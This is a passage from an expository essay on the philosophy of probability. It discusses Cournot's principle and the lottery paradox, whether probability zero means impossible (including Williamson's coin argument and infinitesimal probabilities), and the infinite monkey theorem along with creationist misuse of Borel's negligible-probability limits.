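The lottery raises a harder problem for the principle, which philosophers call the lottery paradox. If we may expect any event with a probability of one in a million not to happen, we may expect ticket 1 to lose, ticket 2 to lose, and so on through all million tickets. Putting these expectations together, we should expect every ticket to lose, but we know that one will win. A stricter limit doesn't help, because for any limit above 0, a lottery could have enough tickets to cause the same problem.

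Shafer (2024), in *Modernizing Cournot's Principle*, reports that many mathematicians and philosophers now regard the paradox as a decisive objection. He quotes Persi Diaconis and the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who call the principle "a remarkably persistent fallacy" and wonder whether its distinguished supporters used it to dismiss questions about what probability means.

The usual reply is that the event must be named in advance, a requirement Vovk regards as implicit in both of Kolmogorov's principles. After the draw, anyone can say that the winning ticket had a one-in-a-million chance, but nobody had picked out that ticket beforehand. The requirement is necessary, but it doesn't resolve the paradox, because a million ticket-holders can each name their own ticket before the draw. If each of them expects to lose, exactly one will be wrong. If each also resolves to call the lottery rigged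 after winning, one of them will make a false accusation in every fair draw.

Kolmogorov dealt with this in a short comment, Remark I. If two statements are each practically certain, then it is practically certain that both are true, though slightly less so. But if there are very many statements, nothing follows about whether they are all true together. The arithmetic is simple, because the probability that at least one prediction fails is at most the sum of the probabilities that each one fails. In the lottery, this gives:

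| Tickets that someone expects to lose | Probability that one of them wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 |
| 10 | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 500,000 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 |

A person making predictions can therefore accept only a limited total risk of being wrong, and each new prediction uses up some of it. Shafer mentions a historical French lottery that drew 5 numbers out of 90. The government ignored the possibility that anyone would guess all five. There are 43,949,268 ways to choose five numbers if the order doesn't matter, so it was very safe to ignore the possibility that one player's guess was right. But with a million guesses in a draw, the chance that at least one is right could be as high as 2.3%.

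This answers the paradox, but it requires us to give up the natural idea that someone who may believe each of several things may believe all of them at once. It is also better to treat the principle as a rule for forming expectations, some of which will be false. It can't be a law of nature under which improbable events never happen, because the winning ticket-holder had as good a reason as everyone else to predict losing and was still wrong.

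### Winning the lottery twice

A woman made the front page of the *New York Times* by winning the New Jersey lottery twice, which the newspaper described as a 1 in 17 trillion long shot. In *Methods for studying coincidences*, Diaconis and Mosteller (1989) called this number "the correct answer to a not very relevant question" (quoted in Singal, 2004, *Coincidences*). The number is the chance that a person who buys exactly two tickets, one in each of two New Jersey lotteries, wins with both. It is plausible because there are about 3.26 million ways to pick six numbers out of 39 and 5.25 million ways to pick six out of 42, and the product is about 17.1 trillion.

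But the woman had bought more than two tickets, and nobody had singled her out before she won. Diaconis and Mosteller asked how likely it is that anyone in the United States wins a lottery twice. They cited Stephen Samuels and George McCabe, two statisticians at Purdue University, who put the chance of a double winner somewhere in the country at better than even over seven years, and at better than 1 in 30 over four months, the time between the woman's two wins.

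A rough model shows how the chance can be so high. Suppose that 10 million people each buy five tickets a week, and that each ticket has a 1 in 4 million chance of winning. In seven years, a player buys about 1,820 tickets and has roughly a 1 in 10 million chance of winning at least twice. The expected number of double winners is then about 1, and the probability of at least one is about 0.64. The extra tickets raise a particular player's chance of winning twice from 1 in 17 trillion to 1 in 10 million, and counting a double win by any player raises the chance to better than even.

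The four-month figure is harder to reproduce. If both wins must fall within the period, the expected number of double winners grows with the square of the period's length. Seven years is 21 times as long as four months, so the model's four-month figure is 1/441 of its seven-year figure, or about 1 in 430. The two published figures are compatible if the seven-year chance is far above even, which would fit Samuels and McCabe's description of a double winner as "practically a sure thing", or if the four-month figure includes people whose first win came earlier.

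Diaconis and Mosteller called their general lesson the law of truly large numbers: "With a large enough sample, any outrageous thing is likely to happen." If something happens to one person in a million each day, it happens 250 times a day in a population of 250 million, or about 91,000 times a year. How large the sample must be depends on the event.

### Events that nobody named beforehand

If we applied Cournot's principle only to events that someone had written down in advance, it would be of little use against cheats. Gurevich and Passmore discuss Nicholas Caputo, a Democrat and county clerk in New Jersey, who held drawings for decades to decide which party got the top line of the ballot. The Democrats won 40 of the 41 drawings. In fair drawings between two parties, the probability that a given party would win at least 40 of 41 is about 1 in 52 billion. In 1985, the state's supreme court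 decided that something was wrong and suggested changes to the procedure, but Caputo was not punished.

The court couldn't have reached this conclusion just from the improbability of the exact sequence, since every sequence of 41 results has the same probability, 1/2^41. Gurevich and Passmore propose that an event counts if someone specifies it independently of the trial's outcome, even afterwards. A very short description can meet this condition, because people could naturally have written it down beforehand. "The clerk's party nearly always wins" is short, whereas most sequences of 41 results have no description much shorter than the sequence itself.

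This can be seen as another use of the risk budget. Suppose we fix a code in which strings of 0s and 1s describe events. Fewer than 2^k strings are shorter than k digits, so fewer than 2^k events have a description that short. If each of these events has a probability of at most p, the probability that at least one of them happens is below 2^k × p. For example, the probability that 41 fair draws produce a sequence with a description shorter than 20 digits is less than 1 in 2 million. Someone who notices a simple pattern afterwards is in much the same position as someone who listed every simple pattern beforehand and added up the risks.

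The code must be fixed first, because otherwise anyone could invent one that gives the actual result a short name. Gurevich and Passmore want descriptions to use terms relevant to the case, such as who is married to the organizer of a lottery. People will sometimes disagree about which terms are relevant, and so may disagree about whether a result is suspicious.

Vovk (2026), in *The universal measure of probabilistically nonrandom objects*, uses simplicity in a different way. He starts from a standard weighting of finite objects in which an object's weight is roughly 2^(−K), where K is the length in binary digits of the shortest program that prints it. He then suggests a "universal Cournot principle", which says that when a physical process produces a single outcome, we shouldn't expect an event of small total weight if someone specified it in advance. Applying the principle wouldn't require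 a probability model of the process. But Vovk calls the idea very speculative, and it doesn't settle which events count as specified in advance. That condition is still needed, because complicated objects all have tiny weights, just as lottery tickets all have tiny chances. The weights also depend on the choice of programming language, by a constant factor so sizable that a weight of one in a million in one language could easily not be small in another.

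### Practical certainty as something to measure

So far, "practically certain" has meant little more than "what we may count on". Galvan (2024), in *Cournot's principle for measure-theoretic probability*, defines it as a testable property. An event is practically certain if it happens in nearly all of a long series of trials that we run after selecting it. Like any measurement, this test can occasionally give the wrong answer.

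Galvan then says that a probability model fits an experiment if there is some threshold below 1 such that every event with at least that probability is practically certain. This must also hold when we treat two or more trials as one larger experiment, with probabilities multiplied as for independent trials. Galvan admits that this last requirement is an idealization.

Galvan proves that at most one model can fit a given experiment. For example, one model of a coin flip may give the coin a probability of 0.5 of landing on its starting side, and another a probability of 0.508. In a million flips, the share of same-side landings is overwhelmingly likely to be below 0.504 under the first model and above 0.504 under the second. If both models fitted, both results would be practically certain, so both would happen in nearly every series of a million flips. That is impossible because they exclude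 each other. The same argument works for any two models that disagree about the probability of some event, because the weak law gives them nearly certain predictions that exclude each other once the series is long enough.

The theorem removes one worry about Cournot's principle, namely that a rule about extreme probabilities might leave intermediate probabilities undetermined. But it doesn't show that any model fits a given experiment, and Galvan leaves that question open. The definition also moves from what happens in nearly all trials to what will happen in this one. Kolmogorov thought this step was reasonable only if we have some reason to assume that this trial has no special features.

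The definition also doesn't make the lottery less puzzling. For each ticket, "this ticket loses" is practically certain in Galvan's sense, although these events can't all happen together. The proof only needs to assume that any two practically certain events can happen together. Galvan thinks it reasonable to require the same of any three, but nobody could require it of any million such events.

### Betting against a forecaster

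Shafer and Vovk have developed an alternative in which people test probabilities by betting against them. A forecaster, who may be a person or a theory, announces probabilities, and a sceptic treats them as offers to bet at fair odds. The sceptic starts with one unit of imaginary money and may bet on every round, but can never risk more than they currently have. Multiplying the starting money by a large factor discredits the forecaster. Cournot's principle then becomes the expectation that a sceptic who bets against a good forecaster won't achieve such a large gain.

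The French mathematician Jean Ville linked betting strategies to small probabilities in the 1930s. By **Ville's inequality**, if the forecaster's probabilities are correct, the sceptic's capital has a probability of at most 1/K of ever reaching K times the original stake.

*Proof.* Suppose the sceptic stops betting once their capital reaches K units. Fair bets don't change the average capital, so the average is still 1 after n rounds. Let q be the probability that the sceptic has reached K by then. Since capital is never negative, its average is at least q × K, so q is at most 1/K. This holds for every n, so the probability of ever reaching K is also at most 1/K.

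A sceptic therefore has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning one unit into 1,000. For example, the sceptic could bet everything on heads each time against a forecaster who gives heads a 1/2 chance. Ten heads in a row would turn one unit into 1,024, with probability 1/1,024.

Strategies that make many small bets can detect much smaller errors. Suppose a sceptic had relied on the 2007 prediction of a same-side bias and, on each of the 350,757 filmed coin flips, had bet 2% of current capital at even odds that the coin would land on its starting side. The capital would have grown by 2% on 178,079 flips and shrunk by 2% on the other 172,678, turning one unit into about 2.8 × 10^16. At the average rate of growth, it would have passed 1,000 units after about 64,000 flips. The strategy counts as chosen in advance because the prediction came before the flips.

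Betting also builds the risk budget into the rules. A sceptic who puts the whole unit on ticket 483,112 collects a million units if it wins, which is a strong reason to suspect the lottery. A sceptic who divides the unit equally among ten tickets can collect at most 100,000. A sceptic who divides it equally among all the tickets is certain to hold the winner but only gets the unit back, so the fact that some ticket won is no reason to suspect the lottery.

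The betting approach still needs Cournot's principle. When the forecaster gives a probability for every event, Ville's results make a large gain for the sceptic equivalent to an event of small probability, and we still have to decide not to expect it. Betting adds discipline and a way to test forecasters who give only a few probabilities or prices. Shafer has since restated the principle so that it rests on past experience. In his version, if a forecaster has withstood certain betting strategies so far, we may predict that the forecaster will withstand similar ones in future. It seems right to treat the rule this way, as an ordinary expectation that the future will be like the past, and as fallible as others of that kind.

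### The trial has to take place

All these versions of the principle apply to trials that take place. Principle B concerns a single realization of the conditions, and Kolmogorov allowed that an event of probability 0 might occur in a long series of realizations. Gurevich and Passmore restate the principle for an "executed trial", and a bet pays out only when there is a result.

If the machine that has a one in a million chance of drawing a 7 each second never stopped, it would carry out one endless trial. Someone who had named the number 7 beforehand would have at least as much reason to expect it to come up as a ticket-holder has to expect to lose. Since the probability of failure is 0, this prediction wouldn't use up any of the risk budget. But Cournot's principle can't give us a reason to think that the machine runs forever. If it breaks down after 1,000 draws, those draws are the whole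 trial, and the probability that none of them was a 7 is about 0.999, the stricter of the two limits that Bernoulli mentioned. By that standard, the principle supports the belief that the machine never draws a 7, even though it would draw one with probability 1 in an endless series.

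## An endless run of heads: whether probability zero means impossible

Suppose someone could toss a fair coin endlessly and complete the series. Each possible sequence of heads and tails has probability 0, so whichever one came up, an event of probability 0 would have happened. Anyone who takes "probability 0" to mean "impossible" would be wrong about at least that sequence.

Outcomes of probability 0 can together have probability 1. Countable additivity would rule this out if we could list all the sequences, but no list contains them all. Given any list, we can construct a sequence whose nth toss differs from the nth toss of the nth sequence listed, for every n. This sequence isn't on the list, because it differs from each entry in at least one toss.

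Cournot's principle survives, because it is a rule about what to expect, not about what is possible. Someone who names the all-heads sequence beforehand can expect it not to come up. Even if infinitely many people, one for each whole number, each named a different sequence, the probability that any of them was right would still be 0.

The problem also arises without endless tossing. Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, considers a dart that is equally likely to land anywhere on a board. The centre of the dart could land exactly on the vertical line that divides the board in half. But for every n, that line lies inside a strip 1/n as wide as the board, so the probability of hitting it must be below 1/n for every n. No positive real number is that small, so if the probability is a real number, it must be zero.

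### Three meanings of "probability 1"

"At least one toss lands heads" has probability 1 in the model of endless fair tosses, even though it is false in one outcome, the all-tails sequence. This probability can be read as a chance, which belongs to a physical set-up, or as a person's credence. The chance is 1 if the coin is fair, the tosses are independent and the tossing never stops. A person who suspects that the coin has two tails will have a credence below 1, even if the coin is fair.

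The philosopher David Lewis treated two of these as the same when he wrote that "nothing with zero chance ever happens", a remark that Howson (2019) quotes in *Timothy Williamson's Coin-Flipping Argument*. Under the standard theory, a completed infinite series of tosses would be a counterexample, because each possible sequence has chance 0. To keep Lewis's claim, we would have to give every sequence a chance above 0.

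### The case for regularity

**Regularity** is the requirement that every possible event have a probability above 0. Any positive real number is too large to be the probability of the all-heads sequence, so Lewis and Brian Skyrms proposed using infinitesimals, which are above 0 but below 1/n for every positive whole number n. Easwaran examines four arguments for regularity and rejects all of them.

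One argument for infinitesimal probabilities is about learning. By the standard rule, a person who learns B should change their credence in A to the probability of "A and B" divided by the probability of B, which is impossible if B has probability 0. Yet some of these updates have obvious answers. Someone who learns that every toss landed the same way should think it equally likely that they were all heads or all tails, but the formula gives 0/0. Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers make the same point in *Infinitesimal Probabilities* (2016) with a fair lottery that has a ticket for every whole number. Given that ticket 1, 2 or 3 won, the probability that it was ticket 1 should be 1/3. If these events have infinitesimal probabilities instead of 0, the division works and gives these answers. Easwaran replies that we can get the same answers without infinitesimals if, like Karl Popper, we treat conditional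 probabilities as basic instead of defining them by division.

Defenders of regularity also object that a credence of 0 makes people stubborn, because no evidence that had a positive probability can raise it. But infinitesimal credences are little better. Updating one on evidence that had an ordinary positive probability means dividing an infinitesimal by an ordinary positive number, which gives another infinitesimal, so such evidence can't make the credence substantial.

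The argument from betting is harder to dismiss. If someone's credence in "all heads" is 0, then $0 seems to be a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if every toss lands heads. But anyone who sells the bet at that price could lose money and can't gain any. Easwaran answers that two options with the same expected value needn't be equally good, since people can use the mere possibility of a loss as a tiebreaker.

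Easwaran suspects that a simpler thought really motivates most defenders. We are more confident in a remote possibility than in a contradiction, so they shouldn't both have probability 0. He replies that a probability model contains a set of outcomes as well as numbers. This set includes the all-heads sequence, whereas a contradiction holds in no outcome. He suggests ranking one event above another if it has a higher probability, or if it includes all the other's outcomes and more. Thong (2023), in *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*, gives a counterexample to this ranking. The ranking correctly places possible events above impossible ones but goes wrong elsewhere. That is a problem for anyone who wants a complete ranking of very improbable events, but we can still use the set of outcomes to tell a possible event from an impossible one.

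### Giving "all heads" an infinitesimal probability

Abraham Robinson showed in the 1960s that infinitesimals can be treated rigorously. Suppose we want a number c that is above 0 but below 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. For any finite set of these conditions, some ordinary number meets them all. A theorem of logic then implies that there is a larger number system in which a single c meets every condition and the ordinary rules of algebra still hold. Mathematicians call the members of such a system hyperreal numbers.

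*Non-Archimedean Probability* (2011) develops a theory of probability using non-Archimedean number systems, which contain infinitesimals. In this theory, every endless sequence of fair tosses has the same probability, 1 divided by an infinite number that measures how many sequences there are. The probability of at least one head is then below 1, but by less than any ordinary positive number.

### Williamson's argument and the replies

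In 2007 the philosopher Timothy Williamson argued that "all heads" must have probability 0 even if we allow infinitesimal probabilities. In his example, someone tosses a fair coin once a second forever. H(1…) is the event that every toss lands heads, and H(2…) is the event that every toss after the first lands heads.

1. H(1…) happens exactly when the first toss lands heads and H(2…) happens.
2. The first toss is fair and independent of the others, so P(H(1…)) = ½ × P(H(2…)).
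3. H(1…) and H(2…) are physically alike, since each is an endless run of heads and they differ only in that one starts a second later. So P(H(1…)) = P(H(2…)).
4. Therefore P(H(1…)) = ½ × P(H(1…)), and only 0 equals half of itself.

The final step works for infinitesimals too, because half of a positive infinitesimal is a smaller one. The argument depends on the claim that H(1…) and H(2…) are equally probable. Williamson supported this claim by imagining another fair coin, first tossed at the same moment as the original coin's second toss. An endless run of heads from the new coin should be as probable as H(1…), because it shouldn't matter when the tossing starts. It should also be as probable as H(2…), because from that moment on both coins are tossed in the same way at the same times.

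Ruth Weintraub replied in 2008 that the events are not physically alike in every respect, because the tosses that matter for H(2…) are only some of those that matter for H(1…). She argued that this difference could explain a difference in probability. In *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins* (2016), Howson criticizes how she put this but agrees that Williamson's argument fails. He notes that H(1…) contains one sequence, HHHH…, while H(2…) contains two, HHHH… and THHH…. If all sequences have the same infinitesimal probability, H(2…) is exactly twice as probable as H(1…), as step 2 requires. Benci and colleagues think that Williamson confused two models, one that starts with the first toss and one that starts with the second.

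Howson is right that infinitesimal probabilities don't lead to a contradiction by themselves. As he notes, the mathematicians Bernstein and Wattenberg showed in 1969 how to give every point between 0 and 1 the same infinitesimal probability, and endless sequences of tosses correspond to such points written in binary. But counting sequences doesn't explain why the two coins should differ. Parker, in *Symmetry Arguments Against Regular Probability*, defends Williamson by arguing that Williamson was comparing physical events, not the sets that represent them in a model. Parker argues that if the laws of physics are the same at all times and places, and chances depend only on those laws and on local circumstances, then two events that differ only in when or where they happen have the same chance.

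Giving this up has strange consequences. Suppose someone has tossed a coin ten times and then starts tossing a new coin beside it. If an endless run of heads has the same infinitesimal chance for every coin, counted from its first toss, the old coin's chance of landing heads on every toss from now on is 1,024 times the new coin's. In his 2019 paper, Howson accepts such discrepancies because they are infinitesimal and well within any reasonable margin of error. No experiment could detect them, but someone willing to ignore infinitesimal errors could also ignore the difference between an infinitesimal and 0, and would then have no reason to introduce infinitesimals.

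Parker also discusses an argument that needs only one random trial. We mark a point on a circle, then a point one radian further round, and so on without end. No two of these points coincide, because a full turn is 2π radians and π is irrational. If we rotate the set by one radian, we get the same set without its starting point. Suppose we now choose a point on the circle at random, so that rotating a set never changes its probability. The set must have the same probability with and without its starting point, so the starting point has probability 0. To keep regularity, one would have to deny that a random choice could be perfectly symmetrical in this way.

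It is also unclear which infinitesimal "all heads" should get. Easwaran considers an attempt to calculate it by imagining that the tosses continue past all the ordinary ones, up to some infinite number N in the hyperreal system. Heads on all N tosses would have probability 1/2^N and would guarantee heads on every ordinary toss, so "all heads" should have probability at least 1/2^N. But for any infinitesimal we choose, some infinite N makes 1/2^N larger than it. The probability would therefore have to exceed every infinitesimal and still be below every ordinary positive number, and no such number exists. Easwaran traces the failure to the lack of any way to single out the ordinary whole numbers as a set within the hyperreal system. We therefore have to choose the value, because we can't calculate it this way. *History of Archimedean and non-Archimedean approaches to uniform processes* (2025)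 records a related worry from the philosopher Alexander Pruss, who claims to show that for any infinitesimal assignment there is another that leads to the same verdicts in every decision.

Easwaran avoids the choice by denying that we can always compare two very improbable events. On his view, H(2…) is more likely than H(1…), because it includes H(1…) and one more sequence, but the new coin's run of heads can't be compared in likelihood with either. This view keeps most of Williamson's intuitions and seems easier to accept than chances that depend on a coin's earlier tosses.

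None of this affects what people should expect from a machine that draws numbers forever. Even if the probability of never drawing a 7 is infinitesimal instead of 0, it is below any threshold anyone might set for Cournot's principle. But infinitesimals make it possible to distinguish such an outcome from an impossible one. In *Remote Possibilities in Branching Time Structures*, Wenmackers (2024) calls outcomes with infinitesimal probabilities remote possibilities, which lie between the impossible and the appreciably possible.

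### Trials that each have probability 0

De Finetti kept real-valued probabilities and gave up countable additivity instead. This is attractive partly because it allows a fair lottery over all the whole numbers. If every number had the same positive probability, the probabilities of enough numbers would add up to more than 1. If every number has probability 0, countable additivity implies that the probability that some number wins is also 0. Without that axiom, each number can have probability 0 even though some number wins with probability 1.

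Such a lottery is hard to design, even as a thought experiment. Norton (2017), in *How to Build an Infinite Lottery Machine*, describes a flea that jumps along a row of N cells and stops at random. If its chance of jumping from cell n to the next is (N − n)/(N − n + 1), it is equally likely to stop in any cell. As N grows, the chance of jumping on from any given cell approaches 1, so in the limit the flea never stops. Norton concludes that an infinite lottery would need exotic physics, but he finds no principle that rules one out.

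A puzzling remark in Kolmogorov's 1933 monograph (Remark II) seems to require something similar. He wrote that an event of probability 0 is practically impossible on a single trial but may still appear in a long enough series. This can't be right for a number of trials fixed in advance, because the probability of at least one success is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, which is 0. With countable additivity, the same is true of an endless series. But Kolmogorov made the remark before he introduced that axiom, and Vovk proves that the remark is consistent with the axioms stated up to that point.

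Vovk's proof constructs a model of endless trials in which each trial has probability 0 of success, but the probability of a success at some time is 1. He uses only sequences with exactly one success. Let e₁ be the sequence in which trial 1 succeeds and all others fail, e₂ the sequence in which only trial 2 succeeds, and so on. Vovk then sorts all sets of whole numbers into "big" and "small" ones, following these rules:

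- For every set, either the set or its complement (all the whole numbers outside it) is big, and the other is small.
- Every set with just one member is small.
- Any part of a small set is small, and combining finitely many small sets gives another small set.

To find the probability of an event, we collect every number k for which the sequence eₖ belongs to the event. The probability is 1 if this collection is big and 0 if it is small. For "trial 5 succeeds", the collection contains only the number 5, so the probability is 0. For "at least one of the first 1,000 trials succeeds", it contains the numbers 1 to 1,000. This is a union of a thousand one-member sets, so it is small and the probability is 0. For "some trial succeeds", it contains every whole number. Its complement is empty and therefore small, so the collection is big and the probability is 1.

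These probabilities add correctly over finite lists of events that can't happen together. If two events can't both happen, their collections share no numbers. The collections can't both be big, because each lies inside the other's complement, and the complement of a big collection is small. If both are small, so is their combination. Addition fails only for infinite lists. "The success comes on trial k" has probability 0 for every k, yet the probability that one of these events happens is 1.

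The trials in any finite list are also independent, so the result doesn't come from a hidden link between them. However, the proof that the sets can be sorted this way is non-constructive. It relies on the axiom of choice or something similar, as does the proof that hyperreal numbers exist, so nobody can spell out which sets are big. Vovk describes another version in which probabilities can lie between 0 and 1, and the probability that the success comes on an even-numbered trial is 1/2.

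Vovk's model and an ordinary model in which every trial is bound to fail give the same probability to any event that depends on a fixed number of trials, so no test with a deadline set in advance could favour one over the other. Yet the probability of a success at some time is 1 in Vovk's model and 0 in the ordinary one. Only countable additivity excludes Vovk's model, and Kolmogorov found the empirical meaning of that axiom almost impossible to explain.

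How much this matters depends on the probabilities for finite series. Endless fair tosses produce at least one head with probability 1 even without countable additivity. But in the series of independent trials that starts at trial 2, where trial n has a 1/n² chance of success, the probability of at least one success by any given trial stays below 1/2. Countable additivity makes the probability for the whole endless series exactly 1/2. Without it, any value from 1/2 to 1 is consistent with all the finite probabilities. Any probability above 1/2 would belong to successes that come later than any date someone could name, so a person who has to act by some date can ignore it.

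### Credence in the model

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities* that nobody should be absolutely certain of anything. He converts a probability P into odds, P/(1 − P), and puts the odds on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase adds 10 decibels. A probability of 0.9999 is about 40 decibels, and 0.99999 is about 50. An observation that is 100 times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false adds 20 decibels, whatever the starting probability. A probability of 1 would be infinitely many decibels, so reaching it would take infinitely strong evidence.

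For example, suppose a coin's chance of heads is either 0.5 or 0.6. If the coin is fair, each toss adds on average about 0.09 decibels of evidence in favour of 0.5. After a thousand tosses the total is typically near 89 decibels, which is overwhelming evidence, but the total remains finite after any finite number of tosses.

The obvious objection is that probability theory needs 0 and 1. The probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1, so the probability that one or the other happens is 1. Yudkowsky admits that without a probability of 1, mathematicians would have to find new proofs of theorems that rely on such sums. He points out that a real die could land on its edge, so we can't be certain that it will show a number from 1 to 6. But we can add "anything else" to the list of outcomes, which gives the full list probability 1, though Yudkowsky finds this solution inelegant. His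 scale shows that finite evidence can't take anyone from doubt to certainty, but that doesn't mean we should doubt that a die will either show a six or not show one.

He is on firmer ground with claims about the world, including the claim that a particular model fits a particular machine. The 1 in a probability-one theorem is conditional on the model. To work out how confident to be in the event itself, a person also has to consider what would happen if the model were wrong. Suppose their credence in the model is 0.9, and their credence in the event if the model is false is 0.2. Their overall credence in the event should then be

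0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92.

Suppose the event is that the machine that draws one number a second draws a 7. If the model is right, the probability of this happening within 58 days is 0.993. If we keep the figure of 0.2 for the case where the model is wrong, credence in a 7 within 58 days is already about 0.914, and letting the machine run forever adds only 0.006. Inspecting the machine could add much more. If an inspection raised credence in the model to 0.99, credence in a 7 within 58 days would rise to about 0.985.

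## Monkeys typing Hamlet

According to the infinite monkey theorem, a monkey that hits typewriter keys at random forever will type all of *Hamlet* with probability 1. The monkey is like the number-drawing machine, except that its chance of success on each trial is far smaller.

### From keystrokes to blocks

Suppose the typewriter has K keys, and every press is equally likely to hit any of them, independently of all other presses. Let L be the number of characters in *Hamlet*. Thomas Robson's proof, in the National Center for Science Education's *Creationism and Pseudomathematics* (2000), cuts the typing into blocks as long as the play. The first L characters form the first block, the next L form the second, and so on. Each block is a perfect copy of *Hamlet* with probability

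p = 1/K^L.

No two blocks share a keystroke, so the blocks are independent. Overlapping blocks would not be independent, because a monkey that types *Hamlet* starting from the first keystroke can't also type it starting from the second. Since p is positive and the same for every block, the probabilities sum to infinity, and by the second Borel–Cantelli lemma the monkey almost surely types the play infinitely often.

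The same argument works for any other finite text. There are infinitely many finite texts, but we can list them, so by countable additivity the monkey almost surely types every one of them.

The monkey almost surely types *Hamlet* even if it prefers some keys and its earlier keystrokes affect later ones, as long as each key has at least some fixed chance ε above 0, whatever the monkey has typed so far. Each block then has a chance of at least ε^L of being *Hamlet*, whatever came before it, so the probability of n failures in a row is at most (1 − ε^L)^n, which approaches 0 as n grows.

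Without spaces and punctuation, *Hamlet* has about 130,000 letters. A monkey with 26 equally likely keys therefore has about 1 chance in 3.4 × 10^183,946 of typing it in a given block of that length.

### What Borel used the monkeys for

The idea of random letters forming a great work is much older than the typewriter. Cicero used it against philosophers who thought that the world had formed from atoms by chance. He wrote that they might as well believe that letters thrown on the ground could spell out the *Annals* of the poet Ennius, and he doubted that chance could produce even one verse. In 1931 the physicist James Jeans credited the monkeys to "Huxley", and others later claimed that the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley had mentioned them in a famous debate on evolution in 1860. There is no evidence for this story, and typewriters were not yet on sale in 1860.

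The typing monkeys appear in Borel's *La mécanique statique et l'irréversibilité* (1913), an article about statistical mechanics, which explains heat and gases by the motions of huge numbers of molecules. *Borel and the St. Petersburg Martingale* (Bru, Bru and Chung, 2009) describes why Borel thought this subject needed probability. He regarded exact starting conditions for atoms as a "pure abstract fiction", because the movement of an atom as far away as Sirius would change them at once, and the tiny change would soon have large effects. But physicists who rely on probabilities can no longer call a departure from their laws strictly impossible.

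Borel imagined a million monkeys typing for ten hours a day to convey how little such remote possibilities matter. He thought it extremely unlikely that they would exactly reproduce the books in the world's richest libraries, and he considered even a brief violation of the laws of statistical mechanics less likely still. In his 1928 lecture, he compared the monkeys to Jeans's example of water freezing when placed on a fire. Neither event is impossible in the absolute sense, but Borel held that we must act as if both were certain not to happen. He ended the lecture by advising his audience to remember that water on a fire never turns to ice.

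In 1928, Arthur Eddington compared monkeys typing at random to the molecules in a vessel all gathering in one half. If anything, the comparison understates how unlikely the gas event is. If each molecule is independently equally likely to be in either half, the probability that N molecules are all in a given half is 1/2^N. With about 611,000 molecules, this is already as small as the chance of typing *Hamlet* in one block, and a litre of air contains more than 10^22 molecules.

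Cicero, Borel and Eddington all used the image to illustrate something that doesn't happen. In 1939 the writer Jorge Luis Borges treated it as something that would happen given endless time. Commenting on the idea that half a dozen monkeys would need a few eternities to type every book in the British Museum, he wrote that, strictly speaking, "one immortal monkey would suffice." Both readings follow from the same model, because the expected number of copies, Np, is practically 0 for any number of blocks that real typists could produce and grows without limit if the typing never ends.

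### How small is negligible?

Borel later attached numbers to the idea of a negligible probability, as others had tried to do before him. In 1777 the naturalist Buffon counted an event with a probability of 9,999 in 10,000 as morally certain. According to Shafer and Vovk, Borel settled in 1939 on three limits: 10^−6 on the human scale, 10^−15 on the terrestrial scale and 10^−50 on the cosmic scale.

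The limits fall because the number of opportunities for an event to happen rises. One person can ignore a risk of one in a million. If a billion people each run a risk of 10^−15, the probability that it happens to any of them is at most one in a million, so humanity as a whole can ignore it too. For the cosmic limit, Borel multiplied 10^9 observable stars by 10^20 observations that people could make of them, according to an account quoted in a blog post, *Can Emil Borel's "Single Law of Chance" be used in the Origins* (2014). An event of probability 10^−50 with 10^29 chances to happen would have a probability of at most 10^−21 of happening even once.

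These are sensible applications of Cournot's principle, but they depend on an estimate of the number of trials, not just on how small the probability is. Creationists have nevertheless turned the cosmic limit into a law that any event less probable than 10^−50 is impossible, however many trials there are, and have used it to argue that life could not have arisen naturally. The blog post cites the fact that Borel gave a cosmic limit as support for this use.

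Robson refutes the supposed law with the example of a computer that prints 100 random digits. Every possible result has a probability of 10^−100, so the law would rule out all of them, but the computer is bound to print one. Like any use of Cournot's principle, Borel's limit applies only to a result specified independently of the outcome.

William Dembski, an advocate of intelligent design, proposed a more careful version of the argument in which he tried to count every opportunity for an event to occur. He set a probability limit of 10^−150, the inverse of the product of 10^80 particles in the observable universe, 10^45 changes of state per second, and 10^25 seconds, which is far longer than the universe has existed. This accounts reasonably well for the number of trials within the observable universe. But we still need a model to calculate the probability that we compare with the limit,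 and a tiny probability may only show that the model was wrong.

The biologist Richard Dawkins illustrated this with the line "Methinks it is like a weasel" from *Hamlet*. The line has 28 characters, so a monkey with 26 letters and a space bar has about 1 chance in 10^40 of typing it in a single attempt. Dawkins wrote a program that started from random letters, made copies with random errors, kept the copy closest to the line, and repeated. It reached the line in about 40 generations. Dawkins acknowledged that evolution has no target, but the program shows that the 1 in 10^40 figure doesn't apply to a process that builds on partial successes, because its attempts aren't independent. The Talk.Origins Archive's *Probability of Abiogenesis FAQs* similarly argue that calculations of the chance of a whole bacterium assembling itself at random are irrelevant to the origin of life, because modern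 theories don't require that to happen.

### Chimpanzees until the end of the universe

In *A numerical evaluation of the Finite Monkeys Theorem* (2024), Woodcock and Falletta calculated what a large but finite number of typists could produce. They assumed a constant population of 200,000 chimpanzees, each pressing one key every second on a keyboard with 30 equally likely keys. Each chimpanzee types for 10^9 seconds, a little over 30 years, and the typing continues for 10^100 years, their figure for the time until the heat death of the universe. That allows about 6.4 × 10^112 keystrokes.

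They then used the finite formula, 1 − e^(−Np), treating every keystroke as a possible start of the text. Where they had only a word count, they assumed 5.7 characters per word, including a space or punctuation mark.

| Text | Expected keystrokes needed | One chimpanzee's lifetime | All 200,000 living chimpanzees | Until the heat death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bananas" | 2.2 × 10^10 | about 0.05 | almost 1 | almost 1 |
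| "I chimp, therefore I am" | 9.4 × 10^33 | 10^−25 | 2 × 10^−20 | almost 1 |
| *Curious George* (1,800 words) | 10^15,155 | 10^−15,146 | 2 × 10^−15,141 | 6.4 × 10^−15,043 |
| All of Shakespeare (884,647 words) | 10^7,448,366 | 10^−7,448,357 | 2 × 10^−7,448,352 | 6.4 × 10^−7,448,254 |

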